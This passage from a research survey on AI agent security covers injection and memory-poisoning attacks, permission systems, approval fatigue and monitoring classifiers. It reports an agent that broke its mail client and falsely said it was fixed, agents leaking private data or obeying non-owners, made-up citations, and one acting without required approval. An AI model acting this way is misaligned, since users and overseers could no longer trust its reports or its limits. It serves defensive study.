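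For a company whose assistant reads mail for many people, the average number of successes is more useful, and calculating it doesn't require attempts to be independent. If attackers got the assistant to read 100,000 malicious emails, a rate of 0.21% would mean about 210 successes on average. The successes might not be spread evenly, since an email that fools the model once will probably fool it again, and an attacker can test several versions on their own account before sending any. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its tests, not the probability of a real breach.

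A crude instruction in a GitHub issue would now usually fail against the best models, and choosing one of them is among the most effective defenses a user has. But some people use other models, and some of those did much worse in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of hostile MCP servers.

### What resistance to injection leaves out

The forged click in Claude for Chrome worked with Opus, Sonnet and Fable because the model received one of Anthropic's own prompts and had no reason to refuse it. Since August, Claude's extension has approved many actions automatically after a classifier checks that they match the user's request. That check is sensible for instructions planted in a web page, but it would help less against a forged click, because the request itself is false.

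False information can also mislead an agent without containing any commands. If a supplier's email gives the wrong delivery date, even a good assistant will probably put that date in the calendar.

Agents can also disclose data without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models on realistic office tasks, made difficult by ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complicated permissions. Under OpenAI's default policy on when to ask for confirmation, the data exfiltration rate was 4.5% for Astra and 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The policy made Sol much safer but did not measurably reduce Astra's exfiltration rate, which was 4.3% without it. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary use should produce fewer.

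## Shared sessions and memory in OpenClaw

An agent can pass one person's private information to someone else even when nobody has attacked it and everything works as designed. OpenClaw, one of the four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, is a useful example because its developers document its boundaries in detail. It is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It came out in November 2025 and had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub by August 2026, according to *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

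### One conversation behind many chat windows

A program called the gateway receives messages from all these apps and assigns each message to a session, the running conversation that the model reads before it replies. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, as of late November 2026 each group chat has its own session by default, and each scheduled job starts a new one. Nearly all direct messages go into a single main session, regardless of app or sender.

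A shared session suits an owner who is the only person talking to the agent. OpenClaw's *The main session* describes asking a question on a phone and following up from a laptop, with the same context in both places. The main session also receives the results of background work and brief notices about activity in group chats.

If several people can message the agent, however, they share that context too. The developers warn that "Alice's private messages would be visible to Bob" and recommend a different setting in this case. By default, OpenClaw requires approval for unknown senders. But an owner who approves a colleague may think this only lets the colleague talk to the agent, when it also adds them to a shared conversation.

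### A medical appointment

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, imagine a laboratory where students share one agent. One student asks it to remember that they will be away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment, and another later asks about Friday availability. Suppose the first student is Mei, who uses Telegram, and the second is Tom, who uses WhatsApp. With the default setting, this could happen:

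1. The gateway adds Mei's message to the main session. The agent replies, and may also save a note in a file.
2. Tom asks who is free on Friday. His WhatsApp window shows only his own messages and the agent's replies to them.
3. The gateway adds Tom's question to the main session, so the model reads it along with Mei's message.
4. The agent tells Tom that Mei is away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment.

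A more discreet model would tell Tom only that Mei is busy. Under contextual integrity, it is appropriate to tell someone scheduling a meeting that she is away, but not why. The reason is in the model's context either way, so Mei's privacy depends entirely on the model leaving it out of its replies.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how reliable that discretion is. In some of its simulated tasks, an assistant could put something a user had said privately into an email thread that other people read. Three recent models with only basic instructions avoided violations in 62%, 82% and 74% of these runs. The study also included matching tasks in which the recipient needed the private detail, so an assistant couldn't do well by withholding everything.

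OpenClaw broke the user's trust in 46 of 174 runs across all types of trap, including those that tempted it to send emails the user hadn't approved. Claude Opus 5.5 with basic instructions did so in 43 of 174. Wajo AI's assistant did best, with 10 violations in 172 runs, but the researchers work for Wajo AI, and OpenClaw had fewer tools than their assistant. The comparison between the two products is therefore less convincing than the evidence that capable models sometimes share private details with the wrong people, even without an attacker.

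### What the isolation settings separate

There are three other things behind the conversation on Tom's screen, each with its own boundary, but he could easily think the conversation is all there is.

| Layer | What it contains | What Tom sees |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation | Tom's messages and the agent's replies | All of it |
| Session | The conversation history that the model reads, possibly including other people's messages | Only his own part |
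| Long-term memory | Files of notes that the agent keeps between sessions | Nothing, unless the agent mentions it |
| Host machine | The memory files, records of every session, login details and other programs | Nothing, unless the agent uses it for him |

OpenClaw's main isolation setting for direct messages, called dmScope, divides only the session.

| Setting | Direct messages that share a session |
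|---|---|
| main (the default) | Everyone's, from every app |
| per-peer | One person's, from every app |
| per-channel-peer (recommended for several users) | One person's, from one app |
| per-account-channel-peer | One person's, from one app and through one account |

With any of the last three settings, Tom's question goes into a different session from Mei's message. These settings also turn off a feature that lets the agent recall text from other private conversations, unless the owner chooses to keep it on. The appointment could still reach Tom in two ways.

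One way is through memory. The agent keeps long-term facts in a file called MEMORY.md, which normally loads at the start of every session, and writes daily notes that it can search. The developers call these files "shared workspace memory", and Tom doesn't get his own copy of them when he gets his own session. Mei asked the agent to remember her absence, so it may well have written a note that a search for "Friday" would find.

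The other way is through the records of past sessions. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that, by default, an agent with tools and no sandbox can list, read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. So while answering Tom, the agent could look up its conversation with Mei. A sandbox limits what the agent inside it can look up, but doesn't hide that agent's transcripts from agents outside the sandbox. The owner can restrict these lookups with a separate setting.

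The developers don't consider this a vulnerability. They treat each gateway as one trust boundary, meant for a single person or a team whose members trust one another. The gateway uses session labels to route messages, not to control who may read a session. Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them, and by default the agent can run commands on the host machine without approval. For people who don't trust each other, the developers recommend separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or under separate operating-system accounts.

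Separate gateways would keep Mei's appointment from Tom but would also remove the shared scheduling that made a common agent useful to the laboratory. The more serious problem is that Mei probably doesn't know which arrangement she is using. The owner can read the documentation and change the settings, but Mei has only a chat window, which looks the same under every arrangement.

### Starting again and deleting

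Some chatbot users start a new chat to clear the memory of the old one. In OpenClaw, typing /new saves the end of the old conversation to the daily notes, then starts a new session and loads recent notes into it. If Mei's message was near the end of the old conversation, Tom could type /new and still get an answer based on it.

The defaults have also changed. In the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Session management*, sessions reset every day at 4 a.m. By late November, there was no automatic reset. Mei's message would stay until somebody reset the session or the conversation grew so long that OpenClaw replaced the older part with a summary. Before summarizing, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information to the daily notes.

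Deleting the appointment later would be difficult too. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes a command that removes memories derived from particular sessions. It selects whole sessions, so if everyone's direct messages are in the main session, using it to remove Mei's appointment would also remove memories that came from Tom. The original transcript would remain, and so could paraphrases and notes that the agent had written directly to a file.

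### What users and researchers have observed

Ma and colleagues studied Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January 31 to April 26, 2026. They used a language model to classify 73,093 first-person accounts by what the user valued, which part of the agent was involved and whether the user got what they wanted. Users' values clustered more around the conditions they set for the agent than around the model itself. These conditions included what the agent cost, what it could reach, what it recorded and when it had to ask.

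Users often liked the agent's output but were less happy about having to supervise it. The value at stake was met in 67.7% of posts that reported an effect on getting tasks done, but in only 10.7% of those that reported exposure to risk. Part of this gap is expected, because people rarely write about a risk when they are pleased with it. The model's labels are also imperfect. They generally agreed well with human coders' labels in a sample of 400 posts, but the coders had seen the model's labels before choosing their own.

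The posts show that people care about what an agent can reach, but not whether they know what it can reach. Someone who hasn't noticed that direct messages share a session has no reason to post about it, so a study of posts will tend to miss misunderstandings that haven't yet caused trouble.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) observed what happens when agents deal with people other than their owners. They put six agents on a live Discord server for two weeks, gave them email accounts and persistent files, and let them run commands without restriction. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some making ordinary requests and others looking for weaknesses.

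Shapira and colleagues documented eleven cases. In some, agents disclosed sensitive information or carried out requests from people who had no authority over them. One agent, asked to delete a confidential email, broke its own mail client and reported the problem fixed, according to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*. An owner who relied on that report would have been wrong about what the agent had done and where the email was.

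The study was exploratory, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. The researchers also recorded six examples of safe behaviour. They had told the agents to help any researcher who asked, which probably made the agents more willing to obey people other than their owners. But owners of shared agents may give similar instructions. The laboratory's agent, for example, should help both Mei and Tom, but that instruction doesn't specify what to keep from each of them.

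### How a false memory lasts

Memory can also carry an attacker's text from one day to another. In July 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, described an attack on personal agents that needs only one email. It has three stages:

1. The agent reads the email, either because the user asked about their inbox or during a scheduled check. The email leads the model to save a false fact or preference in its memory.
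2. The agent's reply to the user doesn't mention the new memory. After a scheduled check, there may be no reply at all.
3. In a later session, the user asks about something related. The email is no longer in the context, but the false memory is, and the agent acts on it.

For example, an agent might save a false note that the user's accountant has changed bank accounts, then use it a week later when the user asks for help paying a bill. By then, the note looks like any other the agent has written. A user who checked that day's emails and web pages for the cause wouldn't find it, because the agent saved the note in an earlier session.

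The researchers counted an attack as successful only if all three stages worked. This happened in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports that in a test with an inbox connected through Google sign-in, the emails passed ordinary spam filters and the agent saved the attacker's instructions in more than half of cases.

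The 87.5% probably overstates how often an arbitrary false memory would work. To build their benchmark, the researchers put 200 candidate memories directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and kept only the 108 that made it behave as intended. This is sensible for studying whether an email can deliver a harmful memory, but it excludes memories the agent would have ignored. Newer models may also resist the emails better.

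OpenClaw's main defence is to record where memories come from. As of July 2026, OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes four labels: owner, agent, untrusted and system. Code outside the model assigns them, so nobody can make a note trusted by writing in it that it came from the owner. The agent can still search for untrusted text, but the automatic process that selects notes for long-term memory excludes it. By late November, according to its *Memory overview*, OpenClaw also excluded memory files recorded as untrusted from the text that loads automatically.

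In July, the developers acknowledged that OpenClaw didn't track where text came from within a single turn, so anything the agent wrote from a web page or tool result got the label of whoever had sent the request. If the owner asked for a summary of their inbox, the summary of an attacker's email would count as coming from the owner's turn. The page with this acknowledgement also gives an example in which a summary of a hostile web page is labelled untrusted, but that protection could fail if the owner had requested the summary.

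The owner can also exclude sessions started by incoming Gmail messages from automatic selection. The agent can still edit MEMORY.md directly during such a session unless the owner restricts the tools that can write to the file.

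## What a granted permission covers when tools and tasks change

What a connector's permission covers can change after a user grants it, just as OpenClaw's default settings can change after setup. The supplier may change the tool, or the agent may start using an unchanged tool for something else. Users can easily assume that nothing has changed, because they approve the connector once and the settings page keeps showing the same name and button.

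### Connectors that change after approval

The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Its report, *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, found that 931 of them (37%) changed in that time. Suppliers added 1,686 tools to existing connectors and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. At that rate, someone with eight typical connectors would have had about three change.

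PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors for changes, so it benefits if they sound alarming. Its totals also mix important changes with trivial ones, since a supplier who only made a description clearer would presumably count as having rewritten it. But some of the individual changes were large:

| Dropbox connector | Start of the study | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
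| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked as destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Adds its own instructions to the context | No | Yes |

A user who connected Dropbox in May to find documents might not expect the same connector to offer tools for deleting or overwriting them in June.

Twenty-one connectors that had been entirely read-only, fewer than 1% of the total, gained tools for creating, editing or deleting things. This was the clearest break with what users had agreed to. The developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey found read-only access reassuring, but a connector that is read-only when someone checks it may not stay that way.

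Changes to the text that a connector gives the model were much more common. During the study, ChatGPT introduced a field that lets a connector add general instructions to the model's context, and 283 connectors began using it. Aleph's instructions tell the model to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with. Aleph probably just wants to improve its product, but users who approved the connector before this change never agreed to send Aleph feedback.

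A new tool may still need permission before it runs. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* describes a setting that lets a company's ChatGPT administrator enable all actions added later, only those that read data, or none. The read-only option would have kept out Dropbox's new write tools, but it wouldn't by itself stop a supplier from rewriting an existing tool's description. PromptArmor found that changes rarely came with a notification or a new request for consent. It studied what the connectors offered, not how agents used the additions.

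A connector can also pass data to companies the user has never heard of. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed 7,517 tools in 487 Claude connectors and judged that 189 connectors had tools highly likely to call another AI service. For example, if an agent searches a user's Zoom meetings, Zoom may send the query to any of twelve AI subcontractors. PromptArmor assessed what the tools probably do and didn't observe the data being sent. A supplier can also replace the model behind its tool without changing anything the user sees. Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, a Russian news report on both studies, reports that Anthropic warns that connected services process data on their own infrastructure and under their own rules.

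### One tool name, many uses

Even when a tool hasn't changed, an agent can use it in ways the user never had in mind. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent a question about a product. The agent requests permission to search the sales folder for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "Always allow". Later in the task, the agent uses the same tool to search the user's whole home directory without another prompt.

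The application doesn't prompt the user about the new folder because it stored the permission under the tool's name. The folder is an argument, which the model fills in for each call, and the application never compares the new folder with the old one. Some applications, including Claude Code, let users limit an "Always allow" rule to one project. But this controls only when the rule applies, so while the agent is working in that project, the search tool can still search the home directory.

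For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, a user wanted a file from the project, but the agent searched the entire home directory. Among reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project. People seldom write about sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these reports can't show how often agents go outside the project.

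Li and colleagues built a program called ConLeash that sits between the application and its MCP servers and replaces the tool's name with a boundary. The boundary has four parts: where the data comes from (the input scope), where it goes (the destination), whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (its effects, such as reading or deleting). Suppose a new call has input scope s, destination d, sensitivity t and effects E, and the user has already approved a boundary with s′, d′, t′ and E′. ConLeash lets the call through without asking only if

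s ≤ s′, d ≤ d′, t ⊆ t′ and E ⊆ E′

Here ≤ means "no broader than", and ⊆ means that the approved set includes everything in the new one. A single file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole computer. If any one part goes beyond the boundary, approval of the other three doesn't help. In the product example, the calls look like this:

| | Search for prices | Later search | Email with a file found there |
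|---|---|---|---|
| Input scope | The sales folder | The home directory | The home directory |
| Destination | The agent's context | The agent's context | An outside address |
| Sensitivity | Not sensitive | Depends on the files | Sensitive |
| Effect | Read | Read | Write |
| ConLeash's response | Allows it once the user has approved the folder | Asks the user | Blocks it |

When the agent first wants to search, ConLeash offers choices such as one file or the whole sales folder, then turns the user's answer into a rule for later calls. The agent compresses the file before trying to email it, but the compressed copy keeps the "sensitive" label, as it would in TaintDroid. ConLeash blocks the email because the user had also written a fixed rule, which no later approval can override, against sending files from outside the project to outside recipients.

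### How well the boundaries worked

The researchers replayed 50 sessions in which six developers at two companies had used the Copilot coding assistant for their daily work. In 291 of the 1,435 tool calls, the agent went beyond what the user had already authorized. "Always allow" permissions for individual tools caught none of these 291 calls, while ConLeash caught 278 (95.5%).

The zero was inevitable, because "Always allow" means the application never asks about that tool again. ConLeash also had an advantage, because the researchers used its definition of a boundary to identify crossings. A crossing isn't necessarily harmful. A fifth of all calls crossed a boundary, nearly six per session on average, and the developers may have been happy with many of them. Each crossing that ConLeash catches interrupts the developer, and the comparison doesn't count any unnecessary prompts it would have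 added.

On a benchmark of 984 sequences of tool calls, which a language model wrote and the researchers checked, ConLeash let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those it should have stopped or asked about. It uses a language model to translate each call into the four parts, and ordinary code then makes the decision. The code takes 8.2 milliseconds, but the translation takes 4.69 seconds per call unless the system prepares it in advance. A wrong translation can also lead the code to a wrong decision.

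Sixteen people then tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow". They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash's lasting permissions had limits, so choosing them more often doesn't necessarily mean people were careless. ConLeash also let 41.9% of calls through without a prompt because they fell inside an existing boundary. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

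Participants wrote 48 fixed rules in their own words, and ConLeash enforced 45. The failures came from vague rules such as "don't touch my photos". ConLeash also can't express some clear rules, including permissions that last only for today and a ban on inviting people from outside the company to a meeting.

The study was small, and one of the researchers moderated each session over a video call, which may have made participants more careful. Li and colleagues show that ConLeash gave participants a chance to stop the agent when it went too far, but they don't report how often participants did so.

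ConLeash also doesn't try to handle malicious servers, and its labels record whether data is sensitive but not whether a stranger wrote it. If instructions on a web page led an agent to put false prices into a file in the sales folder, and the user had approved edits there, the edit would be inside the boundary.

### Approval fatigue

Better prompts help only if people read them. When Anthropic launched auto mode as an automated alternative, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and shell command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many approval prompts. Android users had similarly grown used to ignoring the installation page.

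Most actions a coding agent proposes are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Someone who read every prompt carefully might also approve 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer approval rate of 97%, but reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People may find it easier to judge a plan than a shell command, although rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it.

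In a more direct test described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was comparing people with a product it wanted to make the default, and the testers had less at stake than most users because they weren't working on their own code. Their 13.6% may therefore understate how careful people are with their own files. The low stakes don't explain the drop from 17% to 5% as easily, because they were low throughout.

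Many users have also set up Claude Code to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A common rule lets the agent run any Python program. This rule has the same problem as the file search permission, but on a larger scale, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data over the internet.

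Even a careful reader may not learn enough from a permission prompt. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that asks to run an ordinary command for building a program. The prompt shows only that command, but one of the project's outside libraries is malicious, and the build secretly reads the user's login key.

Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes to files in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the user can review actual changes instead of predicting them from a command. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using it noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's decision. This works for changes to files, but no system can reverse the leak of a password, so YoloFS still has to control access to sensitive files in advance.

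### Letting a model review the agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of this reviewing to another model. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. For riskier actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services, a classifier checks whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead to a bad decision, or the tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

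Three tests of auto mode give very different impressions of how well it works:

| Test | What auto mode had to catch | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's study with paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 89% |
| Anthropic's collection of 52 real incidents | Dangerous actions by an agent trying too hard to help | 83% |
| Li and colleagues' replay | Actions beyond what the user had already authorized | 2.1% |

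In the replay, auto mode approved 1,428 of the 1,435 calls. Six of the seven it blocked were real crossings. Li and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because Anthropic built auto mode to reduce prompts by approving actions that aren't dangerous in themselves. ConLeash instead checks each action against the user's earlier decisions. In one session, an agent working in project A's folder deleted a folder belonging to project B. Auto mode approved this as a local file operation. ConLeash would have prompted the user, because the user had only approved work in project A.

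Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages to find out what the user asked for, and Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized. So Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that auto mode has no notion of what the user has previously consented to. But the classifier has to interpret the messages, and unlike ConLeash, it doesn't keep an exact record of approved folders and recipients.

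In most of the missed incidents Anthropic examined, the classifier that checks the agent's actions detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had approved. For example, one user told the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes. The classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. A permission can therefore be stretched beyond its original meaning even when a model checks each action individually.

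Because there were only 52 incidents, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Auto mode wrongly blocked just 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic recommends it over no checks but says it doesn't replace careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences. That is consistent with the study of paid testers, who mostly did not review carefully. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

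### What users could set in five products

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in late May and early June. They connected each agent to a test email account or a folder, gave it tasks, changed its permissions, and then tried to revoke them.

| Agent | What the user could set | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | It sometimes skipped the prompt under "Needs approval" |
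| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Access to a folder, when the agent asked for it | Users couldn't withdraw access within the app |
| ChatGPT (chat) | Yes or no to each action that needed permission | Users couldn't approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT (agent mode) | Nothing for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without the permission that chat mode needed |
| Codex (desktop) | Individual approval, or automated review | Automated review covered every tool in the session or none |

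The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected for that action. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the browser's log showed that the application had marked the action as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unwanted draft does little harm, since nobody else receives it, but no setting guaranteed that Claude would ask first. A user who wanted that guarantee could only block the tool.

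Cowork's permissions could outlast the task they were for. An old session stayed in the app's history, and if someone reopened it, the agent still had access to the folder. Users might have thought the access had ended because new sessions started without it. They could remove it permanently only through the operating system, if it offered such a control, or by uninstalling the app.

Michael and Roesner conclude that these products tend to make users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely see or control. They couldn't inspect the products' code, and the table may already be out of date because companies change these settings often. The research systems they surveyed weren't better in every respect, since only six of 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it.

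### Predicting what a user would allow

Another way to reduce prompts is to learn each user's preferences. Wu and colleagues, who argued that neither of Android's methods suits agents well, asked roughly 200 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants decided whether it could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. The researchers then built a system that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier ones and those of similar people.

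It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Participants chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions used for the test, so a system that always shared would have scored 69%. The researchers could also have the system decide only when it was confident. It was then right 94.4% of the time, but it covered only 25.9% of requests. At those rates, 1,000 requests would turn out roughly like this:

| Approach | Wrong decisions | Requests left to the user |
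|---|---|---|
| Always share | 307 | 0 |
| Predict every decision | 149 | 0 |
| Predict only when confident | 15 | 741 |

The 149 wrong decisions aren't equally serious. About 103 would be refusals of something the user was willing to share, which might cost an extra prompt or an unfinished task. The other 47 or so would share something the user wanted to keep private, and the user can't reliably take that back. (The two figures add up to 150 because of rounding.)

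Overall, about one in 14 of the system's decisions to share would be unwanted. Asking the user about every such decision would therefore take about 14 prompts for each unwanted disclosure prevented, assuming the user read them all. That is probably too many to protect somebody's taste in films, but worthwhile to protect a passport number. Wu and colleagues suggest requiring more confidence in some areas than in others and leaving out types of data on which people disagree.

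The system was often cautious with sensitive data. It withheld 87.5% of the payment details that people were willing to share, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. More worryingly, it would have shared 28.6% of the employment details and travel history that people wanted to keep private.

These figures measure agreement with the user, not whether the user's choice was wise. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a system that learns from people's choices can learn to do the same. The participants were also choosing for an imaginary assistant, with none of their own data at stake.

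The system records past decisions by tool name, so if a connector kept its name but gained new tools or a new AI subcontractor, the user's old answers would still count in its favour.

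## Whether people notice a misled agent: the HAT-Lab experiment

People judge an action at a permission prompt before the agent takes it. Many attacks also leave traces in the agent's finished work, such as an odd price or an unexplained detail in a form, and a user who notices one can still discard the result. An experiment published in February 2026 measured how often people notice these traces. The researchers built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), where 303 people worked with agents that had already gone wrong in ways the researchers had planned.

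### Three beliefs and nine tasks

The researchers started from three assumptions people make when they rely on an agent: that it reads authentic information, remembers accurately, and acts through faithful tools. In each of the nine tasks, one of these assumptions was false.

Five tasks involved false or hostile information. In one, the participant had to pick the best candidate from a set of CVs. One CV contained hidden text meant for the model, as in David C's recruiter example. The text credited the candidate with a superior education and extensive experience in mathematics, and the agent ranked that candidate higher.

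Three tasks involved memory. In one, a secretary agent booked a medical appointment and then a flight. It remembered the user's recent heart surgery from the first booking and, without asking, wrote it in the "special requirements" field of the flight booking. As with Mei's appointment in OpenClaw, this disclosure didn't need an attacker.

In the last task, a travel agent compared two ride services, QuickRide and MetroHail. The description of QuickRide's tool contained an instruction to add $10 to MetroHail's fare. The agent did so and presented a comparison that looked sound. Invariant Labs' adding tool had redirected email in much the same way.

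Each participant did three of the nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Just over half used AI every day, 89.1% had a degree and 39.3% worked in IT or other technical jobs. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model that the attacks misled 98.9% of the time in preliminary tests. That high rate was useful for testing whether people notice a misled agent, but the experiment can't show how often a current agent would be misled.

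Each participant also saw one of three kinds of warning: a notice shown once at the start, a small icon and reminder beside every reply, or a dialog box that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious and stayed until they acknowledged it.

### How many attacks people noticed

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

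| Warning | People | Attacks noticed |
|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 183 | 47 of 549 (8.6%) |
| Constant reminder | 60 | 36 of 180 (20.0%) |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 45 of 180 (25.0%) |

The researchers describe these percentages as shares of participants, but they look like shares of attacks, because no whole number of people out of 183 comes to 8.6%. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, assuming everyone faced three attacks. They fit every figure, including the separate ones for technical professionals. They would also explain why the researchers elsewhere report that 85 people, or 28% of the sample, noticed an attack, since those 85 people could have noticed 128 attacks between them.

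Fewer people could explain what had gone wrong. Participants correctly identified 2.7% of the attacks with the one-time notice and apparently 17.2% with the interrupting alert. (One passage describes both figures as perception rates, but the conclusion uses 2.7% for correct identification, and 17.2% is too low to be the rate at which people who saw the alert noticed a problem.) So with only the one-time notice, about two-thirds of those who sensed a problem couldn't say what it was.

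The group sizes are a more serious inconsistency. The description of the method lists 101, 103 and 99 people in the three randomly assigned groups, but the results use 183, 60 and 60 without explanation. If the second set is right, people were not divided evenly, and the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. The difference between the one-time notice and the other two warnings is too large to be explained by chance. The difference between those two, 20.0% and 25.0%, could be due to chance, so there is little evidence here that interrupting people works better than a constant reminder.

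Every task contained an attack, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. A participant who answered "unsure" every time would have got a perfect score, and an alert could easily push people towards that answer. The alerts were also unrealistically accurate, because the researchers knew where the attacks were. A real product would need a detector, which would miss some attacks and add to approval fatigue by interrupting people over harmless output.

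I​t is at least clear that the one-time notice did very little. Only 24% of the people who got it noticed it at all.

### The cost of checking

The interrupting alert helped much more with some tasks than with others.

| Task | What the agent did | Noticed with one-time notice | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Stopped searching and made up its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | Wrote "Universität" for "University" | 6.3% | 40% |
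| Email | Sent personal details to an attacker, then deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel | Added $10 to a competitor's fare | 7.9% | 15% |

The researchers attribute this to the effort checking takes. Someone who has just seen an alert can look over a letter or check a citation in a few seconds. To discover that the fare is false, they would have to get a price from MetroHail some other way, and most people won't do that while booking a trip.

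This seems plausible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation, since the researchers didn't vary or measure how much effort checking took. The tasks also differed in whether people could see signs of the attack. "Universität" is on the page, but an inflated fare looks like any other fare, and the email agent was instructed to delete both the attacker's message and its own reply. An alert that sends people back to the agent's output won't help much if the evidence is somewhere else.

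The samples are also small. If the 60 people who got alerts were split evenly among the tasks, about 20 did each one, and the 15% for the travel task is three people. The true rate for that task could be anywhere from 5% to 36%, so it isn't certain that the alert helped there.

### Whether experts did worse

The researchers' most surprising claim is what they call the "Expert's Paradox": technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than everyone else.

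| Warning | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 6.8% (69 people) | 9.6% (114 people) |
| Constant reminder | 18.4% (29 people) | 21.5% (31 people) |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% (21 people) | 26.5% (39 people) |

The difference is small but goes the same way in all three rows, and the researchers don't report a test of it. By the counts worked out above, professionals noticed 44 of 357 attacks and other participants noticed 84 of 552. Comparing people who saw the same warning gives a p-value of about 0.17, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. Accounting for the three answers from each person would probably weaken the result further.

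The gap looks wider in the two coding tasks, where professionals noticed 0.0% and 9.1% of attacks and others noticed 8.1% and 13.5%. But the last two percentages could come from groups as small as 37 people, with three noticing something in one task and five in the other. The researchers did test education, and people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed significantly fewer attacks than people without one (4.64% against 10.68%). They treat this as further support, though those degrees may be in fields unrelated to software.

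The experiment found no advantage from expertise, which is a problem for anyone counting on technical staff to catch attacks. It doesn't establish that expertise makes people worse at catching them.

Skill did help in a study of coding. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote Python programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a bug the visible tests didn't catch. Beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these bugs, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The trend is more believable than the exact figures, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill.

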